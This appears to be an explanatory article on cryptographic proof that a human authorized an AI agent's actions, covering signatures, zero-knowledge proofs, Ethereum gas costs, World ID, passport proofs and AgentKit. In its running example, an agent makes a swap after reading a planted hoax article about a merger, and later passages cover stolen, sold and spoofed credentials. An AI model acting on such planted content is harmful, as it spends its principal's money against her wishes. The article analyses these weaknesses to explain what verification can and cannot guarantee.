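# Cryptographic proof of human authorization for AI agents: what a blockchain can and cannot verify

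## What a blockchain can check, and the five claims behind an authorized action

Cryptographic proof of human authorization is evidence, in a form that a program can check, that a person has permitted an AI agent to act on their behalf. An AI agent is software built around a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools to do things like search the web, call other programs and make payments. When an agent pays, trades or signs for someone, the other party has reason to ask who authorized it. Where a human clerk would show a letter of authority, an agent can present digital signatures and mathematical proofs, which the other party's program can accept or refuse without human review.

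That checking program can run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep jointly. Once the network has confirmed a transaction, nobody can alter or delete it (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026, *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents*). Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, also runs smart contracts, which are programs on the chain that every node runs identically. Anyone can therefore repeat a check that a smart contract has made, and no single operator can quietly skip it. Whoever requests a run pays for it in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, and Ethereum measures the computation in units called gas. Because all nodes must get identical results, a smart contract has access to very little of the outside world.

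### Alice's agent

Suppose Alice holds USDC, a digital token that tracks the US dollar. She lets an agent swap up to 200 USDC a day on one exchange for seven days, so 1,400 USDC at most. The exchange is itself a set of smart contracts. The agent chooses its trades from news that it reads on the web, and it signs them with an agent key, a private signing key of its own. On the third day a request reaches the exchange to swap 150 USDC for ether. "This agent acts for Alice" sounds like one statement about that request, but it contains at least five:

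1. A real person holds the credential that the agent presents.
2. That person gave authority to this agent key.
3. This swap lies within what she granted.
4. The stated model produced the swap from the stated inputs.
5. The swap serves what she wanted.

None of these claims follows from the ones above it. Alice may be real and hold a valid credential, but the signing key may belong to a stranger who names her. The key may be the right one, but the request may be for 300 USDC, more than she authorized. A request for 150 USDC, signed with the right key, may have been typed by the operator of the agent's server rather than produced by the model. The right model may have made a purchase because it read a planted article about a merger that never happened. In that case the first four claims hold, but Alice still loses money. The last claim can also hold when an earlier one fails. Alice might have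 wanted a swap of 250 USDC that day, but the exchange should still refuse it because it exceeds her limit.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, formalize part of this split. In their model, neither "this is agent A" nor "user U delegated a capability to agent A" implies that a concrete request from A is authorized, because authorization may also depend on the resource, the context, the policy version and the time. For the same reason, they separate identity evidence, authorization evidence and execution evidence (evidence of which action actually ran). Their model starts from the agent, so it does not cover whether a human is behind the agent or whether that human would be pleased with the result.

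### Signatures, hashes and commitments

To create a digital signature, the signer's software combines a message with a private key to produce a short string, which anyone with the matching public key can check against the message. A valid signature shows that the private key was used to sign exactly these bytes, but not whether Alice, a thief or malware on her laptop used it. Ethereum has a built-in operation that recovers the signer's address from a signature. It uses 3,000 gas, which *EIP-1108* (Salazar Cardozo and Williamson, 2018) takes as a benchmark for more gas-intensive operations. (An EIP, or Ethereum Improvement Proposal, specifies a change to Ethereum.) This operation is enough for the simplest form of delegation, in which Alice signs a message naming the agent key, a contract records the key, and the contract then accepts requests signed with it.

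All of this assumes that nobody can compute a private key from the public one. That assumption looked less safe at the start of December 2026, when the US National Security Agency announced "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*). Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, the mathematical structures behind most short signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had believed. He inferred this from what the advisory implies, and he says he drafted the piece hastily. The curves he names are P-256 and Curve25519. Ethereum accounts sign with another 256-bit curve, secp256k1, but that difference offers little reassurance. If the weakness extends to secp256k1, an attacker could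 compute Alice's private key and sign a delegation that she never made, and the contract could not distinguish it from a real one.

Ethereum's developers were already arguing about how fast to replace these signatures. Their target for quantum-resistant cryptography is 2029, but the research lab Ethlabs proposed 2027 instead, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). A developers' call in late November ended without a decision.

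A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length (32 bytes for Ethereum's hash), and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value. If the agent publishes the hash of the article it read, anyone who later obtains the article can confirm that it is exactly the same text. But they can't tell from the hash whether any newspaper published that text.

A commitment fixes data without revealing it. A bare hash is not enough when the data are easy to guess. If Alice hashes her daily limit, and everyone knows that it is a whole number up to 1,000, anyone can hash all the candidates and compare. So she mixes in a long random number r and publishes Com(m; r), where m is the limit. A good commitment is hiding, so the published value does not reveal m, and binding, so she cannot later open it to a different m. The random number adds little to the prover's work. When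 Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández added one to the agent identifiers in their prototype, the number of equations that the prover must satisfy rose from 429 to 531, an increase that also includes an unrelated correction.

### What a contract can read

A smart contract can read its call data (the bytes that a sender attaches to a transaction), the state of the chain (balances and whatever contracts have stored) and a few facts about the current transaction and block, such as the sender's address and the block time. This is enough to check Alice's limits. The call data contain the amount and the exchange, and the state contains a running total of what the agent has swapped today. The contract can use the block time to tell whether the seven days are over, to within the interval between blocks, which is about 12 seconds. It needs only one addition and a few comparisons, and no advanced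 cryptography, to check that the swap is within the grant.

A contract cannot open a web page or query a model server. Ethereum has no instruction for either, because every node must get the same result, including one that replays the chain in five years. A news page can change by the hour, differ between countries or disappear. Someone can copy the article or the model's reply into the call data. The contract then has the bytes, and perhaps a signature on them, but it cannot verify that the page ever displayed them and must rely on whoever delivered them.

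A blockchain is even less able to check intentions. Its only record of what Alice wants is the message she signed. If she wanted sensible trades but signed "up to 200 USDC a day", the contract enforces only the 200 USDC limit.

### Proof systems and proof soundness

Sometimes the data needed to answer a question are too large for the chain, or secret. For instance, Alice may not want other traders to learn her daily limit. A zero-knowledge proof lets a contract check a statement about data it never receives.

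The starting point is a relation R(x, w), which equals 1 when the secret data w support the public statement x, and 0 otherwise. The verifier has x, the public input. Only the prover has w, the witness. For a secret limit, x could consist of the day's total, 150 USDC, and the commitment h that Alice published. The witness w consists of the limit m and the random number r. Then R(x, w) = 1 exactly when Com(m; r) = h and 150 ≤ m. Three algorithms do the rest, in the formulation that Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández use:

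- Setup(1^λ, R) → pp produces public parameters for the relation. The security parameter λ determines how hard forgery is.
- Prove(pp, x, w) → π produces the proof.
- Verify(pp, x, π) → 1 or 0 accepts or rejects it, without w.

Their prototype uses Groth16, a proof system with very short proofs. Its Setup needs secret random values that the participants must destroy afterwards, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

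Yao and colleagues set out the properties that such a system must have. Completeness means that an honest prover with a valid witness convinces the verifier with probability at least 1 − negl(λ), where negl(λ) shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in λ. Proof soundness means that no prover can get a proof of a false statement accepted with probability greater than negl(λ). Zero knowledge means that an algorithm called a simulator, which receives x but not w, can produce output that the verifier cannot distinguish from a real exchange. The verifier could therefore have produced, without the prover, anything it can extract from a real proof, so the proof reveals nothing about w.

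Proof soundness in this bare form is too weak for the contract. Suppose Alice committed to a limit of 100 USDC, so that a total of 150 is too much. Hash functions map many inputs to few outputs, so some pair (m, r) with m = 500 almost surely gives the same h. The statement "some limit of at least 150 opens this commitment" is then true, even though nobody can find the pair. The contract needs knowledge soundness, the stronger guarantee that a prover who gets a proof accepted must possess a witness, in the sense that an algorithm could extract it from the prover. Since the commitment is binding, the only witness that Alice's agent can possess is the real one. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández define their soundness game by the nonexistence of a witness, a condition that an attacker's statement will seldom meet when the relation contains many hashes. Their security argument, however,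 invokes knowledge soundness and depends on it.

They also assume that the circuit, the system of equations that encodes R for the prover, encodes the relation its designers intended. This second assumption is easier to violate in practice. USDC amounts have six decimal places, while many other tokens have eighteen. A programmer who encodes totals with six places and limits with eighteen turns Alice's limit of 200 USDC into 200 trillion. Proofs under this circuit would still be valid, because soundness concerns only the relation that the circuit encodes.

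Proof soundness concerns only whether anyone can get a proof of a false statement accepted. It is a worse mistake to confuse this with the everyday sense of "sound", in which a sound action is one that serves what the authorizing person wanted. The purchase prompted by a hoax article may carry a valid proof that it stayed within Alice's limit, and even a valid proof that the stated model chose it. A larger λ would make such a proof harder to forge, but it would not improve the purchase. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández note that a commitment to a request is not even evidence of the agent's internal intent. It is a step further from being evidence of Alice's.

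### Why contracts verify proofs and do not run models

Running even a small language model on the chain, with every node repeating the computation, would use far more gas than a block allows. A model with one billion weights needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it produces. An early-2026 draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal lists 8 gas for a modular multiplication, so a single token would use about 8 billion gas. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum-Gebühren brechen ein* reports that the limit for a whole block has been 60 million gas since November 2025. One token would therefore fill about 133 blocks, or 27 minutes of Ethereum's entire capacity. Storing the model would take even longer. At one byte per weight, it would occupy 31 million storage slots. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* gives 22,100 gas for a write to a new slot, so loading the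 model would take the entire network about 38 hours. These are rough figures that count only the multiplications and the writes.

Succinct proofs avoid this. The prover does the heavy computation off-chain and submits a short proof, which is much cheaper to check than the computation is to repeat. A Groth16 proof consists of three points on an elliptic curve, A, B and C, 256 bytes in all, whatever the size of the computation. The contract checks one equation:

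e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(L, γ) · e(C, δ)

The points α, β, γ and δ are constants from the setup, and e is a pairing, a function of two curve points that can be used to check products of hidden numbers. The public inputs x₁, …, xₙ enter through L = K₀ + x₁K₁ + … + xₙKₙ, where the K's are also constants. The check needs four pairings, plus one multiplication and one addition of curve points for each public input.

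Ethereum has built-in operations for these steps on a curve named alt_bn128. Salazar Cardozo and Williamson set the current gas charges at 34,000 per pairing plus a fixed 45,000 for each pairing check, 6,000 for a multiplication and 150 for an addition. A statement with four public inputs (say the day's total, the commitment to the limit, an expiry time and a one-time number) uses the following amounts of gas.

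| Step | Calculation | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Four pairings | 4 × 34,000 + 45,000 | 181,000 |
| Four public inputs | 4 × (6,000 + 150) | 24,600 |
| Total before call data | | 205,600 |

The check would have used 582,000 gas at the original rates, which were 80,000 per pairing plus a fixed 100,000 in the Ethereum Improvement Proposals specification of the pairing check, and 40,500 per input. Call data for the proof and the four inputs add at most about 6,100 gas. The base charge of 21,000 gas applies to any transaction, so the swap would incur it anyway. By Salazar Cardozo and Williamson's formula, the four pairings took about 7 milliseconds on the slower of the two client programs they considered. The check still uses almost 70 times as much gas as recovering a signature, so a proof wastes gas where a signature and a comparison are enough, as with Alice's public limit.

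*Replace alt_bn128 Precompiles With EVM Bytecode*, an undated draft by Paul D., puts the curve's security well below the 128 bits that cryptographers usually aim for (an attack that needs roughly 2¹²⁸ steps). The chance that a false proof passes verification on Ethereum is therefore less negligible than the definition of soundness suggests. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge that Groth16 also does not withstand quantum computers.

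These prices were still in force at the beginning of December 2026, when the main network's latest upgrade was Fusaka, from December 2025. Its successor, Glamsterdam, should follow in late January or early February 2027, according to CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date*. Glamsterdam changes many gas prices, but *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025), an up-to-date directory of those changes, lists none for the curve operations. An earlier draft would have raised the price of a curve addition from 150 to 314 gas, but new benchmarks made the increase unnecessary. The increases are mostly for creating and using stored data, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026). They affect authorization because a contract that must refuse a second use of the same proof has to record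 the first. The charge for creating a storage slot rises from 20,000 to 97,920 gas, so the record would cost almost half as much in gas as the check.

All of this gas currently costs little. On 26 November 2026, CoinLab measured a median gas price of 0.062 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and listed ether at $1,692, so the 205,600 gas for one check would cost 0.0000127 ether, or about 2.2 cents. The median swap on Uniswap, a large exchange on Ethereum, used 174,617 gas in CoinLab's sample. A proof would therefore more than double the gas used by Alice's trade, but at one trade a day it would add only about 15 cents over her seven days. The gas price can jump, though. BTC-ECHO reports that the network's fees reached $6.58 million on 29 October, about 17 times the daily average of the third quarter, with hardly more transactions than usual. At 17 times the November gas price, one check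 would cost about 37 cents.

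## Proving that a real person exists behind a credential

The first of the five claims behind Alice's swap is that a real person holds the credential the agent presents. A contract can't verify this directly, so someone off-chain has to examine the person's body or a document and record the result in a form that programs can check.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) gave the general idea its name in *Personhood credentials*, which proposed a credential that shows its holder is a real person, but not which one. They argued that AI systems were becoming too hard to tell from people, and too cheap to run in large numbers, for tests like CAPTCHAs to keep them out. An issuer, either a government or a private organization, would give each person at most one credential, and services could not link a holder's activity across sites. The issuer would not have to use biometrics (measurements of the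 body). The practice is older than the name, as data protection regulators had been looking into World, an iris-scanning project then named Worldcoin, since mid-2023, according to Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*.

### Enrollment in World ID

World's credential is the World ID. To get one, a person looks into the Orb, a ball-shaped iris scanner from Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, a copy of an earlier edition of the project's white paper, describes the process. For Alice it would go like this:

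1. Her phone generates a secret s, a series of random bytes, and computes its hash H(s).
2. She shows the Orb a QR code from the app, so the Orb learns nothing about her phone or its network connection.
3. The Orb checks that it sees a human, photographs both irises and converts the images into an iris code, a string of bits that describes their texture.
4. The Orb signs a message containing H(s) and the iris code and sends it to a server.
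5. The server checks the Orb's signature and compares the iris code with every code on file. It counts the positions at which two codes differ (their Hamming distance). If the new code is far enough from all the others, the server stores it and passes H(s) on.
6. Another program collects such hashes from many people and writes them to a contract on Ethereum in batches. A single insertion takes about a million gas, while a batch of 100 takes about 350,000, or 3,500 per person.

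The uniqueness check works only if iris codes from the same eye are similar. Two photographs of the same eye never give exactly the same bits, and a hash function would turn that small difference into two unrelated values. The iris code therefore cannot be a hash, although press accounts often describe it as one.

This comparison gets harder as more people enroll. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity put the number of enrolled people at 18 million in spring 2026, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. If p is the probability that two different people's codes are close enough to count as a match, the probability that the server wrongly rejects a newcomer is about 18,000,000 × p. To keep this below 1%, p has to be below about 1 in 1.8 billion. World could reject fewer honest people by requiring a closer match before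 it rejects someone, but then more people could enroll twice.

People who rely on World ID seem to have to trust World's server as well as the Orb, although WorldDAO describes the Orb as the only component that others must trust. The contract accepts new hashes only from World's server, and the proof that comes with each batch shows that the server filled empty places and updated the record correctly, but not that an Orb signed for any of the hashes. Whoever runs the server could therefore add a hash without an eye scan, at least in this version of the protocol. WorldDAO's own list of fraud scenarios includes a similar one, in which the developers of the Orb's firmware secretly generate World IDs.

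### Membership proof and nullifier

World arranges the hashes as the leaves of a Merkle tree. A program hashes neighboring leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. Showing that a leaf belongs under a given root requires only the neighboring hash at each level. A tree with 30 levels has room for about a billion leaves, and showing that any one of them belongs requires only 30 neighboring hashes.

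Alice could prove her enrollment by publishing her leaf and its path, but then every service would recognize her by her leaf. Her phone instead creates a zero-knowledge proof. The public input consists of the root, an identifier a for the application and the action in question, and a nullifier N. The witness consists of s and the path. The relation holds exactly when both of these equations do:

MerkleRoot(H(s), path) = root

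N = H(s, a)

The first equation shows that the prover knows the secret behind some enrolled leaf. The second ties the nullifier to that secret, so the prover can't choose a new nullifier. If Alice tries to open a second account at the exchange, she gets the same N, and the exchange can refuse. At another application, a is different, so N is too, and nobody can link the two N values without s.

The exchange's contract has to check that a is its own identifier, that the root is current or recent, that the proof is valid, and that N is not on its list of used nullifiers. Without the check on a, an attacker could reuse a proof Alice made for another application.

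Like a signature, the proof shows only that someone used the secret s, and an AI agent can store s as well as Alice's phone can. The exchange also learns that an Orb (or someone with access to World's servers) once approved the matching hash, and that nobody has used this secret for this action before. WorldDAO therefore goes too far when it says the verifier knows that a verified human being initiated the transaction.

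The anonymity also has a small gap. A phone can't easily download the whole tree, so it requests its path from an indexing service, which can then link the phone's internet address to its leaf.

### What World ID 4.0 changed

In this older design, anyone who steals s can compute H(s, a) for every application and so find out where Alice has used her credential, including before the theft. TACEO, a cryptography company, built a service to prevent this, and World now uses it.

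World released version 4.0 in April 2026. It replaced a credential tied to one device with an account, for which users can replace keys and recover access, as Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports. According to World ID's *world_id_primitives*, the documentation of the protocol's code, an account can have several keys, and the nullifier depends on the user, the application and the action. It also depends on a second secret k, which a network of servers holds in shares so that no single server knows it. TACEO's description of the calculation comes down to four steps:

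1. The phone hashes its input x (the user, the application and the action) to a point P on an elliptic curve.
2. It multiplies P by a random number b and sends the result, bP, to the servers. Since b is random, they can't infer x.
3. A sufficient number of servers each apply their share of k, and the phone combines their replies into kbP.
4. The phone removes b, which leaves kP, and hashes this value again to get the nullifier.

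The IRTF's *RFC 9497* specifies functions of this kind, including a verifiable variant that lets the user confirm that the servers applied the right key. TACEO calculates that using 13 servers around the world, any seven of which suffice, adds about 315 milliseconds to the roughly one second a phone needs to produce a proof. The security firm Least Authority audited the circuits for this scheme (*TACEO*, 2026).

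A thief with Alice's key could still try to request her old nullifiers from the servers one by one. World's servers therefore expect each request to contain a fresh one-time number and, in most cases, the application's signature, according to the source code of World ID's *world-id-primitives 0.9.0*. An application that cooperated with the thief could presumably still sign such requests. The servers also reject applications that are not in World's registry, so a proof now depends on more than the phone and the chain.

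Another drawback is that the new account keys and the servers' secret k both rely on elliptic curves, whereas the older key was just a hash of random bytes. The servers publish a curve point from which nobody should be able to compute k, but someone could do so if the weakness that Valsorda inferred from the NSA advisory extends to this curve.

Version 4.0 also has sessions, which let an application recognize a returning user. World says sessions confirm that the same verified human is present throughout an interaction. But without a new biometric check, a session only shows continued control of the same account.

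### Passport chips

Self and ZKPassport, two apps for proving facts about a passport, need no special scanner because the issuing state has already enrolled the holder. The chip in a modern passport contains the printed personal data, a photograph of the face, and a file of their hashes, signed by the state. A phone can read the chip by radio and then prove in zero knowledge that the personal data match the signed hashes, that the signature is valid under a key on a list of accepted state keys, and that a requested fact, such as the holder being over 18, follows from the data. The verifier learns this fact and a nullifier, but not the name or passport number.

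The verifier has to trust whoever maintains the list and every state on it, because any of those states can sign a passport for a person who does not exist. The phone's proof shows that a state signed the data, but not that the right person is holding the passport. Anyone who has read the chip, such as a hotel clerk, may have a copy of the signed file. Some chips can sign a fresh challenge with a key that never leaves the chip, which someone with only a copy of the file cannot do, but the app has to request this signature and include it in the proof.

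The issuing state could also identify users if the nullifier were only a hash of the passport data and the application's identifier, because it could compute that hash for each of its citizens and look for matches on the chain. TACEO proposes the same remedy as for World, a second secret that the state doesn't have. TACEO's *Distributed Nullifiers* lists zkPassport as a production user of TACEO's network.

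World also accepts passports, but Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* describes these passport-based credentials as a lower-assurance signal than an Orb scan.

### An attestation for one grant

World ID and passport proofs hide who the person is. For a contract or a regulated payment, the other party may instead want a person it can hold responsible later. *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a format for this. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one.

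The attestation is a signed statement that an identified person passed a liveness check, a biometric test that the person was alive and present. It includes a reference to the person's identity credential, the time and type of the check, a period within which the check must have taken place, an address for checking whether the attestation is still valid, and a one-time number. This number binds the attestation to one "issuance event", such as Alice's signing of the seven-day grant, so nobody can reuse her liveness check for another grant. A verifier must reject the request if the attestation is missing, stale or revoked, or if the number doesn't match.

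On the third day, when the agent requests the swap, the attestation shows that Alice was present when she made the grant, but not that she is present now or remembers the agent. A contract can check the signature and the number on its own, but somebody has to post the attestation's current status on-chain.

An attestation can also require several people, for instance two of a company's three directors. Each person must pass their own liveness check and sign their own statement, and each statement must come from a different capture system. Zagarella prohibits counting one person twice, but his format has no uniqueness check like World's. A verifier may therefore not notice when two credentials from different issuers belong to the same director.

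Zagarella also leaves the quality of the biometric check out of scope. The attestation is therefore only as good as its issuer's practices.

| | World ID | Passport proof | Verified Human Root Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | Someone controls an enrolled credential and has not used it for this action | An accepted state signed the document, plus the requested fact | An issuer vouches that a particular person was present when the grant was made |
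| Whom it must trust | The Orb's makers and operators, World's servers | The issuing states, the maintainer of the key list | The issuer and its liveness check |
| What is unique | The irises | The document | The issuance event |

### Sale, coercion and forgery

Each of these systems checks a person once, and none can verify who uses the credential afterwards. Suppose a stranger pays Alice for her World ID. He can then get proofs as valid as her own, whether she gives him her phone or keeps it and approves a proof whenever he asks.

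It is hard to say how common these sales are. Sada reports that users have used their credentials 150 million times, or about eight times each, but that count includes any uses of sold credentials. The incentive is clear. Matt Moynahan, who runs the security firm GetReal Security, gives the example of a 19-year-old in Nairobi who signs up for $40 in tokens. If a buyer offered another $40 for the credential, a thousand of them would cost $40,000. Nullifiers can't prevent these purchases, but they force the buyer to find a thousand people, whereas a thousand email addresses would cost almost nothing.

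World has two defenses. The first is face authentication, in which the phone compares a selfie with the picture the Orb took at enrollment. WorldDAO's *World ID*, another chapter of the older white paper, states that nobody can be sure the phone runs the right code or that its camera input is real, and recommends the method only for lower stakes. Face authentication may make resale harder, but it does little against rental, since the seller can look into the camera on request. The second defense is that sellers can return to an Orb and have their World ID reissued. A buyer who expects this will pay less for long-term control of the ID, but not for its use in a single vote next week.

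In the older design, reissuing a credential produced a new secret and therefore new nullifiers, so someone who reported a lost phone could claim a one-time reward twice. Version 4.0 may avoid this because its nullifier depends on the account rather than on a single key.

AI agents are likely to make credential rental harder to detect. When services expected a human at the keyboard, round-the-clock automated use of a credential was suspicious. A service that admits agents, for example through World's AgentKit, has to expect such use from honest customers too.

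A verifier cannot distinguish coercion from consent. Unlock-bc lists the risk that a government could obtain millions of IDs by force, along with the risks of rented IDs, hacked phones and 3D-printed fake people that pass the Orb's scan. INSS, at the US National Defense University, warns that adversaries could acquire World IDs covertly. Requiring several people to approve, as Zagarella allows, helps against an attacker who can threaten only one of them, but it would not stop a state that can threaten them all.

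A stolen phone is a more ordinary problem. A thief who can unlock it can produce valid proofs until Alice notices the theft and replaces the key, which version 4.0 lets her do.

An attacker can forge liveness by deceiving the sensor or taking over the device behind it. The Orb combines several types of camera with programs that look for fakes, but WorldDAO concedes that no biometric system is entirely immune. Taking over an Orb would be worse. An attacker with its signing key could invent random iris codes, which would all pass the uniqueness check because they differ from everyone's. World can block the IDs that a compromised Orb issued, but only after somebody discovers the compromise.

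Fakes are already common in other biometric checks. The identity verification company Smile ID attributes 87% of failed biometric verifications in southern Africa to AI spoofing, according to a headline in Biometric Update. The figure covers only failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many fakes got through.

Passport proofs have another weakness because many people legally hold two passports. If the nullifier depends on the document, a dual national has two nullifiers and can open two accounts at an exchange that wants one per person. The designers could compute the nullifier from the name and date of birth instead, but then two people who share both would count as one, and anyone who changed their name would count as a new person. The states that issued the two passports have not broken the rule of Adler and colleagues, which applies to each issuer separately.

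### Consent, privacy and exclusion

Regulators have objected more to how World recruits people than to its proofs. Kenya's data protection authority found that Tools for Humanity had scanned irises without the required impact assessment, and that people had not given their data voluntarily, because the company paid them in cryptocurrency. The authority has since confirmed that the company deleted Kenyans' biometric data. According to Biometric Update's *World’s success in LatAm is based on dubious grounds*, Brazil's regulator banned such payments in 2025 because they could influence consent, especially among vulnerable people. The same article cites an investigation by the Chilean organization Amarantas, which found that most people who gave World their biometric data were single mothers in economic need. Chile's Supreme Court ordered World to erase the data of a 17-year-old.

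Colombia went further in October 2025, ordering the project to close and delete its iris codes and templates. UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?* reports that Spain's authority issued a formal warning in February 2026.

Much of the dispute depends on whether an iris code is personal data. Lucía Camacho of the organization Derechos Digitales says that World denies this, arguing that it has technically transformed the data. Tools for Humanity emphasizes that the Orb keeps images only in temporary memory and deletes them after the check, that the user's phone gets an encrypted copy, and that multi-party computation protects fragments of each code. This method lets several servers compare codes together without any of them holding a complete one. This is safer than a central database because a thief would have to break into several servers. But the servers together must still be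 able to match Alice's eyes to her earlier code if she comes back, or the uniqueness check would fail. Data that allows this match seems to be data about her.

Deletion conflicts with uniqueness for the same reason. After World erases a person's iris code, it can't recognize that person if they enroll again. The person can then have two World IDs unless World also disables the old one.

World also excludes people. Forrester's *The Web Needs A Way Of Proving That You’re A Real Person* objects that users need a smartphone and must manage their own keys. They also need access to an Orb, and World accepts only adults. According to Forrester, World responds to those who prefer passports that more than half of the world's population has no digitally verifiable ID. If that is right, passport proofs exclude more people than Orbs might, but the figure comes from a company that sells the alternative.

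Many people have not used Orbs even where they are available. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) notes that World has struggled to persuade everyday internet users, and describes new integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder and others. Moynahan objects that a one-time check, which World developed for consumers, is a poor basis for corporate security. World replies that key replacement, recovery and sessions in version 4.0 make its credential suitable for companies.

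Kim Hamilton Duffy, one of Adler's co-authors, has since said in a discussion with World's Patel that she worries most about "latent surveillance", the capacity for tracking built into widely used authentication services, according to Biometric Update. She wants legal rules to complement the technical protections and considers Utah's state-endorsed digital identity program a better model. Dock's summary of the discussion lists keeping enrollment voluntary and giving people a realistic way to opt out among the hardest problems. Both get harder as more services ask for the credential. If Alice's exchange accepted only World IDs, she would have to trade elsewhere to avoid the iris scan.

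## Linking a verified person to an agent's key

Alice's World ID shows that somebody enrolled, but it contains nothing about her agent. Verifying the second claim behind her swap, that she authorized this agent key, requires a link between the credential and the key. World offers one in AgentKit, a developer toolkit it released in beta in March 2026 and opened to more users in June.

According to AlexaBlockchain, AgentKit extends x402, a payment protocol for software that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025 and later backed through a joint foundation with the network company Cloudflare. Suppose Alice's agent wants to read an article on a news site that charges agents. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), the site's server replies with web status code 402, "Payment Required", and payment instructions. The agent's wallet, the program that holds its keys and funds, pays in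 USDC, and the server grants access without any human involvement. A site that adds AgentKit can request evidence of a human in addition to payment or instead of it.

### Registration and later requests

Registration happens once per wallet, and Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained* lists the steps. Alice gives a command-line tool the agent's wallet address, a short identifier that Ethereum derives from the public key. The tool looks up a one-time number and asks her to verify with her World ID in World's phone app. A relay server then sends the registration to AgentBook, a smart contract on World's own blockchain, World Chain. AgentBook links the address to an anonymous identifier for the person who approved it.

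What happens when the agent later asks for an article appears in SkillsMP's *Using AgentKit as an Agent*, a copy of World's instructions, and in the guide of Browserbase, a company that rents out web browsers to agents:

1. The site's 402 response contains a challenge with its domain, the address of the page, a one-time number and the current time.
2. The agent puts these fields and its wallet address into a short text message, signs it with the agent key, and sends the result along with its next request.
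3. The server decodes the message and checks the fields. By default, a challenge expires after five minutes.
4. The server recovers the signer's address from the signature.
5. It looks up this address in AgentBook and, if it finds an entry, gets the person's identifier.

If the wallet is a smart contract, step 4 changes slightly. An owner key signs, and the server calls the wallet's contract to check whether the signature is valid.

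None of these five steps involves a zero-knowledge proof. Alice's World ID proof covers the registration, which may be months old. Each request shows only that someone holding a registered key signed a message in the last few minutes. Browserbase claims more than this when it says AgentKit proves "a real human is behind this agent."

The signed message contains the address of the page but not the content of the request, so if a program between the agent and the server changed a swap from 150 to 300 USDC, the signature would still be valid. ERC-8128, which Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* describes as a standard for signing web requests themselves, can prevent this if the signature covers the whole request.

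AgentBook's identifier is anonymous, so Alice's exchange can't tell whether the person who registered the agent key also owns the USDC. The exchange still needs a delegation signed with the key to Alice's account. If the exchange runs on Ethereum, its contracts also can't read World Chain directly, so someone has to deliver the AgentBook entry to them in a form they can check.

Some services check even less often. Browserbase checks the AgentKit signature only when a browser session starts, and the session stays verified until it ends. Anyone who has the session's connection address can use the browser. The websites it visits see neither the wallet nor the World ID, so they have to rely on Browserbase's check.

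### Copied, sold and shared keys

If a thief copies the agent key from the server where Alice's agent runs, the thief's signatures are as valid as the agent's, and AgentBook returns Alice's identifier for both. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of China's national identity system for agents, finds the same problem when an agent shares its key with sub-agents. Nobody can tell their signatures apart, so a verifier can trace an action only to the group.

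The thief can use up Alice's free quotas and may get her banned. Browserbase points out that one wallet can serve for both payment and identity. This is convenient, but the thief then also gets the agent's USDC. Using separate keys for payment and identity would limit the loss.

The June version adds another secret that a thief could copy. According to Unchained, users now connect their World ID through an interface called ToolRouter, generate an API key (a password for programs) and link an agent such as Claude Code or Codex. A program normally has to send an API key with its requests, so the key can leak in more places than a private key, which can sign without leaving its storage.

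Alice could also sell her agent key to another operator. This is easier than renting out her World ID, because she keeps her phone and credential, and the buyer doesn't need her approval for each use. She may not even have to hand over a key, because the registration steps require an address but no signature from the wallet. She can apparently register an address that the buyer created. Browserbase's guide says the wallet holder must be Orb-verified, but the described procedure only establishes that the person with the phone is Orb-verified.

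A person is allowed to register many agents. U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents* notes that one person can delegate to several agents, and that platforms can recognize that those agents belong to the same person.

### What per-person limits achieve

AgentKit is most reliable for limiting how much each person can get from a service. If K people have registered and a service gives each of them q free uses, their agents can get at most K × q free uses in total, however many agents they run. The limit holds even when keys are stolen or sold, because all of a person's agents, and all copies of their keys, draw on the same quota.

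*Human-Verified Agent Email* (Pico, 2026) describes how the email service AgentLair applies this. A registered person's agents can send three free emails, and each further email costs 0.01 USDC. The fee alone would not stop a spammer, who could send 10,000 emails for 100 USDC. A fee is even less useful for protecting scarce goods such as tickets, because a scalper is willing to pay it.

World tested a per-person limit by giving away 500 hats, one per verified human. Agents found the store, applied the discount and completed the orders. Unchained reports that people in four countries claimed all 500, and that creating extra agents did not help anyone get more. A scalper would have needed 500 registered people to get all the hats. That would have cost $20,000 at $40 per person, the price in Moynahan's example. Concert tickets may be valuable enough to justify such a price.

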